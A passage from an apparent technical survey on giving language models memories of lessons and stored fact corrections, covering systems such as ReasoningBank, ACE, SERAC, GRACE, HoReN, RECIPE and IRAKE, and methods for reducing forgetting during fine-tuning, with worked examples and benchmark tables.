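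Records of whole attempts are long and full of irrelevant detail. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the model turn each attempt into a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded without seeing a correct answer, and it draws lessons from both failures and successes. They compared this with Synapse, an earlier method that stores the attempts themselves. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed on WebArena, a benchmark that uses realistic websites.

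| Model | No memory | Stored attempts (Synapse) | Stored lessons (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 |

The lessons helped all three models several times as much as the raw attempts did, and the agents also needed fewer steps. On websites, a model can often check whether it has succeeded, for example by looking for the order in the basket, but checking its own answer to a factual question is harder. A model that answers "Francis" when asked who the pope is will probably also rate that answer correct, and it may then store a lesson that reinforces the mistake. Self-written lessons can replace a person's correction only where something outside the model reveals the error.

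*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that usually gets this outside evidence by running code and observing the result. One model plays three roles. The "generator" attempts a task, the "reflector" works out what went right or wrong, and the "curator" writes new entries for a list of advice called a playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not the model, merges the new entries into the list and removes near-duplicates.

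This division of labour is meant to prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues saw in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older system in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. At one point the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without any notes. ACE changes only individual entries, so a single bad update can't erase the rest. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks over strong alternatives.

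*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (January 2026), a successor to ACE, treats ACE's three roles as one possible procedure for writing the notes and has an agent develop others. The resulting notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

Another successor concentrates on how to organise the lessons. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory*, sort short problem-solving strategies into groups of similar ones. A new strategy joins the existing groups it resembles, or starts its own if it is different enough. For a question with embedding $e$ from domain $d$ (here mathematics or physics), group $k$ receives the weight

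$$w_k = \frac{\pi_{d,k}\, p_k(e)}{\sum_j \pi_{d,j}\, p_j(e)}$$

where $\pi_{d,k}$ reflects how common the group is in that domain and $p_k(e)$ how well the question fits it. If two groups fit a question equally well and one is three times as common, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The system takes the most typical strategy from each of the leading groups, so it doesn't fill the prompt with five versions of the same advice.

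Ramji and colleagues started each system with an empty memory and let it collect strategies while it worked through a test. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen3-32B and Granite-4.2-30B, two mid-sized models, solved.

| Memory | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, physics | Granite, mathematics | Granite, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 22.5 | 15.9 | 25.5 | 15.3 |
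| ACE | 21.0 | 17.7 | 27.9 | 16.4 |
| Grouped strategies | 24.1 | 20.5 | 31.9 | 18.1 |

Every memory helped in mathematics, but in physics Dynamic Cheatsheet slightly lowered both models' scores and ACE had no effect on Granite's. The models received no feedback on which of their solutions were correct, so some of the strategies probably came from wrong solutions.

In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested MERIT, a system that records its own corrections on database questions. MERIT gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct up to seven attempts to repair a wrong SQL query. After each attempt, the benchmark reports whether the result is right, but doesn't provide the correct query. If an attempt succeeds, MERIT stores the change that turned the last wrong query into a right one. If all seven fail, it stores the last attempt as a warning. For later repairs,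 it retrieves up to three successes and one warning.

| What the model could use | Spider (%) | BIRD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 58.90 | 38.40 |
| Repeated attempts, no memory | 66.34 | 47.35 |
| Repeated attempts with MERIT's memory | 69.79 | 48.44 |
| The same, with memories from other databases only | 68.86 | 45.70 |

Repeated attempts helped more than the memory, and on BIRD the memory's contribution is barely distinguishable from chance. The warnings added only about a tenth of a point on either benchmark. A different method, in which the model writes reflections on its failed attempts, reached 51.24% on BIRD but only 68.38% on Spider, and it used more tokens than MERIT on both. Outside a benchmark, MERIT would also need someone to mark which queries were right. Vo and colleagues note that many deployed databases provide only error messages or a user's delayed confirmation.

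The most consistent result came when Vo and colleagues let MERIT retrieve only repairs made on other databases. Accuracy fell on both benchmarks, and on BIRD it fell below the score without any memory. A repair often depends on how a particular database's tables are named and joined, so applying it to another database can turn a fixable query into a wrong one.

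## Which questions a correction should change

The repairs that MERIT stored could do harm when it applied them to another database. A correction can also affect too few questions. The argument for storing corrections depends on the assumption that neither happens.

Testing this requires deciding which questions are in scope. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) count a question as in scope if the correction affects its true answer. Their main example, "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", dates from Johnson's time in office. Suppose a model still named his predecessor, Theresa May, and an operator stored this correction.

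| Question | In scope? | Answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the British government? | Yes | Boris Johnson |
| Where is Boris Johnson the prime minister? | Yes (hard) | The United Kingdom |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK prime minister. | Yes (hard) | False |
| Where was the UK prime minister born? | Yes (hard) | New York |
| Who is the prime minister of Canada? | No (hard) | Unchanged |
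| What continent is Mount Whillans found on? | No | Unchanged |

Answering a hard in-scope question takes some reasoning from the correction, because the answer isn't simply "Boris Johnson". The question about his birthplace also requires a fact that the correction doesn't contain. A hard out-of-scope question closely resembles the correction, but its answer should stay the same.

For some questions, it is less clear whether the correction should change the answer. If someone had asked who would represent the UK at the following year's G7 summit, a model might have answered "Theresa May". One person would want the correction to change this answer, since the prime minister attends the summit. Another would object that the correction doesn't establish who will be prime minister by then.

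The test data that Mitchell and colleagues used contain a similar dispute. One correction in their fact-checking test states that only 7 of the 16 teams in the AFC, a conference of American football teams, reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The claim that fewer than half the teams did so between 1995 and 2017 is labelled out of scope, but it follows from the correction, because no more than seven teams can have made it in the shorter period. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the right scope may be ambiguous. Their system learns scope from examples labelled by people or programs, so it learns any questionable labels too.

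A case that teaches a relation should affect questions of one type. For example, the case about Stanford's colours should affect questions about any school's colours, but not questions about a school's mascot, even if the wording is similar.

### Edit success and drawdown

Two measures show how well a correction fits its scope. Edit success is the share of in-scope questions that the system answers as desired after the correction. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answers change:

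$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x \in I}\, \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = y_x\} \qquad \mathrm{DD} = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x \in O}\, \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) \neq f_{base}(x)\}$$

Here $I$ and $O$ are the in-scope and out-of-scope test questions, $f_{base}$ is the system before the correction, $f_e$ is the system after it, and $y_x$ is the desired answer to question $x$. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If a corrected system gets 8 of 10 in-scope questions right and changes its answer to 1 of 20 out-of-scope questions, its edit success is 0.8 (ideally 1) and its drawdown is 0.05 (ideally 0).

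Drawdown counts every change in an answer, including one from wrong to right, so it can be above zero even if accuracy stays the same. CBR-KBQA's steady score on the other questions in the education experiment therefore doesn't rule out drawdown.

The result also depends on which out-of-scope questions the testers choose. Almost no system will confuse a question about the prime minister with one about Mount Whillans, so Mitchell and colleagues made the test harder by picking out-of-scope questions whose embeddings were close to the correction's.

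### A store with a gate

CBR-KBQA passes 20 cases to its reuse module for every question, even when they fit the question poorly. SERAC, built by Mitchell and colleagues, first checks whether any stored correction applies. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a store of corrections, a scope classifier that makes this check, and a second model that answers the questions a correction applies to. Mitchell and colleagues call the second model the counterfactual model because it answers as if the correction were true.

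For a new question $x$, the classifier $g$ estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored correction $z_i$. The highest of these probabilities is $\beta$, and it belongs to the correction $z^*$. SERAC then answers with

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{base}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the counterfactual model, which receives both the correction and the question. Suppose the store holds two corrections, one naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and one naming Scott Morrison as prime minister of Australia. The scores below are invented.

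| Question | Score for the UK correction | Score for the Australian correction | Which model answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the British government? | 0.97 | 0.12 | Counterfactual | Boris Johnson |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK prime minister. | 0.81 | 0.06 | Counterfactual | False |
| Who is the prime minister of Canada? | 0.36 | 0.41 | Original | Unchanged |
| Where was the UK prime minister born? | 0.44 | 0.05 | Original | Eastbourne |

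The last answer is wrong because it comes from the original model, which still gives Theresa May's birthplace. A score above 0.5 might not have helped, because the counterfactual model would then have had to supply Johnson's birthplace itself, and it was much smaller than the original model in the question-answering tests. SERAC also uses only one correction per question, so it can't combine two.

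Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of corrections and questions labelled as in or out of scope. They trained the counterfactual model separately, to give the right answer to an in-scope question when it sees the correction. The usual version of the classifier turns the correction and the question into embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ and computes

$$g = \exp(-\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2)$$

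A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of ln 2, or a distance of about 0.83. The gate therefore applies a fixed distance threshold in a space where training has placed in-scope questions close to their corrections.

SERAC was tested on T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights, with ten corrections at a time. The QA test uses rephrasings of the corrected question as in-scope questions and random questions as out-of-scope ones. QA-hard adds reversed and true-or-false questions to the in-scope set and uses out-of-scope questions that resemble the correction.

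| Method | QA: edit success | QA: drawdown | QA-hard: edit success | QA-hard: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the corrections | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.321 | 0.109 |
| Returning the stored answer | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.515 | 0.132 |
| Retrieve and prompt | 0.487 | 0.030 | 0.278 | 0.027 |
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.028 |

Returning the stored answer works well for rephrasings but fails on the hard questions, because a stored answer such as "Boris Johnson" doesn't answer a true-or-false question. SERAC did much better on the hard questions. It also changed about 3% of the answers to similar questions that the correction should not affect, compared with 11% for fine-tuning.

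The retrieve-and-prompt version uses SERAC's classifier but gives the correction to the original model instead of the counterfactual one. Its edit success on QA was only half of SERAC's. Both versions found the same corrections, so T5-large must often have failed to use them. This weakness matters less with today's models, which mostly followed even false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. With such a model, an operator could probably keep the classifier and drop the counterfactual model.

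Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the gate. On QA-hard, it let through 98.5% of the rephrasings but only 85.5% of the hard in-scope questions. Given the right correction, the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those hard in-scope questions correctly. The gate also wrongly let through 3.3% of the hard out-of-scope questions. These mistakes usually lead to wrong answers, because the counterfactual model answered only about 4% of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

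A classifier that processes each correction together with the question can compare them word by word, and it reduced both kinds of error. Edit success on QA-hard rose to 0.983, and drawdown fell to 0.009. But this classifier has to run once for every stored correction each time someone asks a question, whereas a system that compares embeddings can compute those of its corrections in advance.

Even this classifier performed poorly on numbers and dates. In the fact-checking test, it rejected only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims (some of which, like the one about the AFC, may belong in scope). Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is hard to use an embedding to distinguish a report of 105,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States from one of 111,000. An operator who stores last month's figure therefore can't assume that the classifier will keep it from being applied to a question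 about this month's.

### Gates that hold thousands of corrections

SERAC's performance on the QA test hardly fell when Mitchell and colleagues increased the number of corrections to 75. A deployed system might collect thousands, and each new correction is another that the gate could wrongly match to a question.

Later work usually reports three scores. Reliability is accuracy on the corrected questions, generality is accuracy on rephrasings of them, and locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same (in effect, one minus drawdown).

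GRACE, published in 2023, uses distance inside the language model to determine which questions a correction changes. As the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. For each correction, GRACE stores the list from one chosen layer, a replacement for it, and a radius. If a new question's list falls within that radius of a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement and the model continues from there. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

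Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) argue in *HoReN* that this distance is the wrong measure, because the direction of a list's arrow identifies the fact, while the arrow's length varies with incidental features such as the wording. Suppose a stored list is (0.6, 0.8), with a radius of 1, and a rephrased question produces (1.8, 2.4). The second arrow points in the same direction but is three times as long. The cosine similarity is 1, but the distance is 2, so GRACE finds no match. The HoReN system rescales every list to length 1 and matches by cosine similarity.

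HoReN also moves each question a little towards the stored corrections before it applies the gate:

$$\mathbf{q}' = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{q} + \gamma\,\mathbf{m}}{\|(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{q} + \gamma\,\mathbf{m}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the question's rescaled list, and $\mathbf{m}$ is an average of the stored lists, weighted heavily towards those most similar to the question and rescaled to length 1. Fang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1. If a rephrasing has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the right correction and $\mathbf{m}$ coincides with that correction, the step raises the similarity to about 0.852, just above the threshold of 0.85 that they used for Llama-3.1-8B. An unrelated question is about equally far from all the corrections, so the step should not bring it closer to any one of them.

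After 1,000 corrections to Llama-3.1-8B, generality was 0.07 with GRACE's distance, 0.33 with cosine similarity and 0.93 with the extra step. Since the step moves a question so little, most of the rephrasings that cosine similarity alone missed must have been only slightly below the threshold. More steps would not be better, because Fang and colleagues prove that the standard version of the step, repeated indefinitely, pulls every question, related or not, towards the stored corrections.

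A single threshold doesn't suit every question, a problem that *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses. Its system, RECIPE, learns an extra entry called the knowledge sentinel, which stands for "no correction applies". RECIPE uses the nearest correction only if the question is more similar to it than to the sentinel. Suppose one question scores 0.62 against its nearest correction and 0.55 against the sentinel, and another scores 0.70 and 0.74. RECIPE applies a correction only to the first question, while a fixed threshold of 0.65 would apply one only to the second.

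When Chen and colleagues replaced the sentinel, a learned threshold, with a fixed one, generality after 1,000 corrections fell from 92.3% to 86.6% and locality fell from 95.4% to 88.6%, averaged over three datasets. The learned threshold therefore improved both the reach and the precision of the corrections, whereas raising or lowering a fixed threshold improves one and worsens the other.

The following results are for 1,000 corrections from zsRE, the collection of questions that also underlies SERAC's QA test.

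| Study and model | Method | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 14.7 | 12.6 | 2.7 |
| | GRACE | 42.0 | 33.4 | 96.7 |
| | RECIPE | 96.3 | 95.3 | 99.98 |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | GRACE | 99 | 5 | 100 |
| | HoReN | 99 | 93 | 99 |

The two studies report different reliability for GRACE. In a third, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tested it on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, and it never produced the new answer. The models, data and scoring differ, so comparing systems across papers is risky. In all three studies, GRACE rarely carried a correction over to a rephrased question.

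RECIPE turns each correction into three learned pieces of input and places them before the question. When Chen and colleagues used the correction's plain text instead, Llama-2 answered 27.4% of the corrected questions as desired, compared with 27.3% without a correction. The text evidently had almost no effect on Llama-2's answers, as with T5-large.

Fang and colleagues extended their test to 50,000 corrections. HoReN's reliability stayed above 0.99 and its generality above 0.91, but its locality fell from 1.00 to 0.89. These scores count matching tokens, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. This was an easy test of locality because the questions that should have kept their answers were unrelated to the corrections.

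WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from Wikidata, is harder because its out-of-scope questions share subjects and related relations with the corrections. After 1,000 corrections, HoReN's generality on this benchmark was 0.75 and its locality was only 0.65, meaning that about a third of the tokens had changed in answers that should have stayed the same. A memory that rarely changes answers to random questions can therefore still wrongly change many answers about the people and places in its corrections.

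### Tests in which a correction always applies

A gate can help only on questions where the model should ignore the store. Singh examined 1,689 questions from three benchmarks of corrected facts and tried three actions on each: repeating the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text, and ignoring the store. Ignoring the store was never the only action that worked. A simple fixed rule that never ignored the store did exactly as well as an ideal gate that picked the best action for each question.

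Each question was about a fact that somebody had changed, so the benchmark counted the model's own, older answer as wrong. When Singh removed the relevant correction from the store for a random half of the questions, ignoring the store became the only right choice for 52 of them, and the ideal gate gained 4.2 percentage points on the fixed rule.

Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks can't measure the decision goes too far. The drawdown tests for SERAC include out-of-scope questions, and Singh reports locality scores for CounterFact in the same paper. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a high score that comes only from corrected questions. Asking the corrected question again is a weak test of a point fix for the same reason. Asking about a different relation of the same subject would be more informative, such as Harvard's mascot after a correction about its colours.

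### Consequences two steps away

Correcting one fact can change the answers to questions that depend on it. If Boris Johnson becomes UK prime minister, the answer to "Where was the UK prime minister born?" changes to New York. To answer it, a system has to connect two facts, that Johnson is the prime minister and that he was born in New York. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether corrected models get such questions right.

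Most systems that keep corrections in a store split the question into simpler ones and search the store for each. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this method that they call edit skipping. Suppose the store contains the fact that Donald Trump is president of the United States, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. The model's first simpler question may be "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", which is not similar enough to the stored fact about the president for the search to find it. The model then answers from its weights, without using the correction.

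A model can also split a question too finely. In one test, the store contained the deliberately false fact that Los Angeles is in Asia. An earlier system, PokeMQA, missed this correction because it generated a sub-question about which state Los Angeles is in, rather than which continent.

Liu and colleagues' system, IRAKE, searches the store before it splits the question. If a stored fact looks useful, IRAKE shows the model the simple question that the fact answers, to guide how the model splits the original question. IRAKE also keeps a case memory of multi-step questions it has answered correctly, and shows the model how the most similar one was split. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B on 2,002 sets of MQuAKE questions.

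| Method | Corrections for one set only (%) | All corrections together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 23.3 | 0.8 |
| MeLLo (2023) | 36.6 | 14.3 |
| PokeMQA (2024) | 48.2 | 36.8 |
| IRAKE (2025) | 65.3 | 55.2 |

Each set contains three wordings of the same question, and the set counts as correct if the system answers any of them correctly. A user asks a question only once, so these scores overstate how often a user would get a correct answer. IRAKE's score fell from 55.2% to 44.8% when every step of the reasoning also had to be right. Using GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama, IRAKE scored 46.8% with all the corrections together. Newer and larger models may split questions better, but these results don't include any.

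Most of IRAKE's advantage came from searching first. Its score with all corrections fell from 55.2% to 42.1% without the guidance from stored facts, and to 51.6% without the solved examples. Older MQuAKE results also need some care, because in the version with 3,000 sets, Liu and colleagues count 998 cases where a correction from one set invalidates the expected answer of another. A system that holds all the corrections at once can lose points for applying them properly.

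When a search finds no correction, the system can use the model's own knowledge or stop without answering. Both options are risky because a failed search doesn't show whether there was no correction to find or the retriever missed it. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) notes that existing methods often use the model's own knowledge, which can contradict the correction. The first version of Singh's system stopped whenever a step had no stored correction, and it answered only 5.0% of the questions. But most steps in these chains involve facts that nobody has changed, and once the system used the model's own knowledge for those steps, its score rose to 47.5%.

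The position of the corrected fact also matters, at least for fine-tuning. Suppose the correction changes who the UK prime minister is. The answer to "Who leads the country where Big Ben stands?" is the name the model was just trained to produce, but to answer "Where was the UK prime minister born?" the model has to use that name to find another fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of two-step questions correctly when the corrected fact came last, but only about 30% when an unchanged fact followed it. In one test set, 241 of 300 two-step questions were of the easier kind, so the average concealed most of the weakness. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, did better on the harder kind than the uncorrected model did on the original chains, which suggests that the weakness isn't inherent in training.

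With a store of corrections, the difficulty probably shifts to finding the right one. The question about the prime minister's birthplace contains the words "UK prime minister", so a search should find the correction easily. The question about Big Ben doesn't contain those words, so the system has to work out which country the question refers to before it can search.

RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model's answers reflect the consequences of a correction and whether other facts about the same subject stay the same when they should. Singh compared several methods on 100 of the benchmark's corrections, using Qwen2.5-7B.

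| Method | Consequences correct (%) | Other facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Correction placed in the prompt | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| INLAY | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| ROME | 16.5 | 10.7 |

ROME changes the model's weights. INLAY, Singh's own system, keeps corrections in a store and forces the model to output the stored answer when its gate finds a match. This works for the corrected question, but the model can't reason from an answer that arrives only as it writes its output. INLAY's gate also often matched on the subject regardless of the relation, which would explain why INLAY lost more than half of the other facts. Putting the correction in the prompt preserved the most other facts and got the most consequences right, though it still missed more than half of the consequences.

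Chen and colleagues report a much higher score for RECIPE on RippleEdits, 85.5% on related questions after 1,000 corrections. But they had trained RECIPE on other examples from the same benchmark, so its training covered the kinds of consequence that the test contains.

A system that writes database queries avoids part of this problem. Once someone has updated the prime minister in the database, a query for the birthplace of the UK's prime minister returns New York, and the system doesn't need to retrieve a correction. But when a case teaches a new relation, the retriever has to find that case for every question that uses the relation, even as one step of several. CBR-KBQA searches once, with the whole question. If someone asks for the colours of the university that a politician attended, a case that covers only a university's colours has to compete with cases about politicians. SPARQL-LLM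 splits the question and searches for each part, so it is more likely to find the simple case if the model splits the question in the right place.

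## Why fine-tuning damages other answers, and how the damage can be reduced

Adding a case to memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, even when the retriever misses that case. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the fourth premise of the argument for storing corrections is that this damages other answers. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, fine-tuning on only the new questions cut accuracy on the other questions from 59.6% to 1.3%. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens and how training can avoid it.

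### A model with two weights

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has the weights (1, 1). It correctly answers the old input (1, 1) with 2. An operator wants it to answer the new input (1, 0) with 3, but it gives 1. If the loss is half the squared error, each training step is

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\,(f(\mathbf{x}) - y)\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $y$ is the target. The second number in the new input is 0, so training on this input never moves $w_2$. The first weight rises until the new answer is right, which gives the weights (3, 1). The old answer is now 4. It went wrong because both inputs use $w_1$ and nothing in the training checked the old answer.

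The weights (3, −1) give the right answer to both inputs, and training on both examples finds them. With a step size of 0.5, the first step leads to (2, 1), just as before, because the old answer is still correct at the start. At (2, 1) the old answer has risen to 3, and its error pulls both weights down. The next steps lead to (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25), and the weights eventually settle at (3, −1). Since the model could give both right answers, the damage came from how the operator trained it.

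A large language model has billions of weights, so it has far more room for new answers than a small model, but it also has far more old answers to protect, and nobody can list them all. Corrections are also awkward training data because they tend to be few and narrow. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a small set of examples on one narrow subject makes forgetting more likely than a large and varied set.

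### Early work and the usual measure

McCloskey and Cohen described the effect in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. A well-known remedy from 2017, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$L(\mathbf{w}) = L_{\mathrm{new}}(\mathbf{w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how much the old answers depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, the old answer depends equally on both weights. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $\lambda$ are all 1, training ends at (2, 1), where the new answer is 2 instead of 3 and the old answer is 3 instead of 2. The penalty has a separate term for each weight, so it discourages lowering $w_2$ even though that would offset the effect of raising $w_1$ on the old answer.

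Researchers usually measure forgetting by backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks by the end of training. If a model learns $N$ tasks in sequence, this comes to

$$B = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(A_i^{\mathrm{end}} - A_i^{\mathrm{learned}}\right)$$

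where $A_i^{\mathrm{learned}}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ just after the model has learned that task, and $A_i^{\mathrm{end}}$ is the accuracy on it once the model has learned all of them. Suppose a model scores 80% on the first task and 70% on the second just after learning each, but only 60% and 65% after learning a third. Its backward transfer is (−20 − 5)/2, or −12.5 points. The measure covers only the tasks that somebody tests.

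### Replaying old examples

Replay applies the remedy that worked for the two weights. The training program mixes old examples with the new ones and minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}[\ell] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}[\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\lambda$ sets how much the old examples count. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, studied which examples to replay and when. Their system estimates a memory strength $m$ for each old example, which falls at every training step:

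$$m_{t+1} = m_t \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha + \gamma\,\phi(\ell)}{S}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the base decay rate, and $\gamma\,\phi(\ell)$ speeds up decay for examples with a high loss. Replaying an example resets its strength to 1 and increases its stability $S$, so the next decay is slower. For example, if the fraction is 0.1, the strength halves in about seven steps, and doubling $S$ increases this to about fourteen. The program replays weak examples more often and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays.

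Lu and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. These are the average scores on a test of general knowledge and two mathematics tests.

| Training | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| MSSR | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

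The gains are modest, and not all of them come from better retention. MSSR also raised scores on competition mathematics by two to three points, although the models were trained on that subject last, so no later training could have made them worse at it.

Replay doesn't always help. In *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory*, Le and Venkatesh (2026) trained six models on a sequence of question-answering datasets. The average final accuracy was 61.2% both with and without replay, and EWC reached only 61.7%. Pasupat and colleagues, by contrast, stopped their voice assistant from forgetting by mixing in old examples. Whether replay helps presumably depends on how many old examples it includes and how well they represent what the model should retain.

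*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that an operator may not have the old examples. Companies that release a model's weights rarely release all its training data. Lin and colleagues also consider replay hard to sustain, because the amount of material to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

### Training small added matrices

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

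$$W = W_0 + AB^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and the number of columns in each is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An operator who dislikes the result can remove the addition and get the old model back exactly.

While the addition is in use, however, it affects every question that passes through the matrix. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) sums up the usual trade-off in its title. When Le and Venkatesh trained the same LoRA matrices on one dataset after another, the models still forgot a good deal. Their method, ProCL, divides a matrix into slots and uses the input to decide how much each slot contributes, so that different kinds of question change different slots. After training, it merges the result into ordinary LoRA matrices. ProCL raised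 average accuracy from 61.2% to 69.1%.

Low rank also limits how much text the addition can store. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *How LoRA Remembers?* that training reduces the loss more when the rank is higher and less when the text is longer. But a low average loss does not guarantee a correct answer, because if the model gets one unlikely token wrong, the rest of the answer can be wrong too. With rank 64, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 59.3% of the entries in an artificial phone book after ordinary training, and all of them when training concentrated on the tokens to which the model still gave a low probability. Qwen3-8B reproduced all the entries with either kind of training.

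### Training on the model's own outputs

The two-weight model has only one right output for each input. A language model can usually solve a problem in many acceptable ways, and how much it forgets depends partly on which one it learns. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given solution, even if it is very different from what the model would generate. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful solutions more likely.

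In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly affected the scores on older benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. *GFT* (2026) reports a similar difference on other mathematics tests.

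To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a small network that recognised both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, and counted any even digit as a correct label for an even one. A picture of a 4 could therefore be labelled 2. Forgetting, measured on the clothing, closely followed the shift in the network's outputs on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{new}}\left[\mathrm{KLD}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

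where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. A curve based on this shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. What matters, on this account, is how far the examples lie from what the model would have produced anyway.

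Penalising the shift may not prevent forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, with Qwen3-8B, a weak penalty left forgetting almost unchanged, and a stronger one could slow the learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. The penalty used the divergence in the opposite direction from the earlier finding, so this isn't an exact test of that finding. Restricting the directions in which the weights could move worked more consistently.

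Researchers also disagree about how much training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and much less on whether the model learned from its own outputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning is safe from forgetting, and derives a limit on forgetting from how much the model's outputs on the old task shift. Measuring that shift also requires old data.

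An operator with a correction usually has a right answer but no reward function. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, devised a method for this situation. It uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" receives a question $x$ together with a worked example $c$ that answers it, and the "student" receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's:

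$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KLD}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c))$$

In practice, the divergence worked better with its direction reversed. The teacher is like a reuse module that has been given a retrieved case. Self-distillation trains the model to answer without the case as it would with it.

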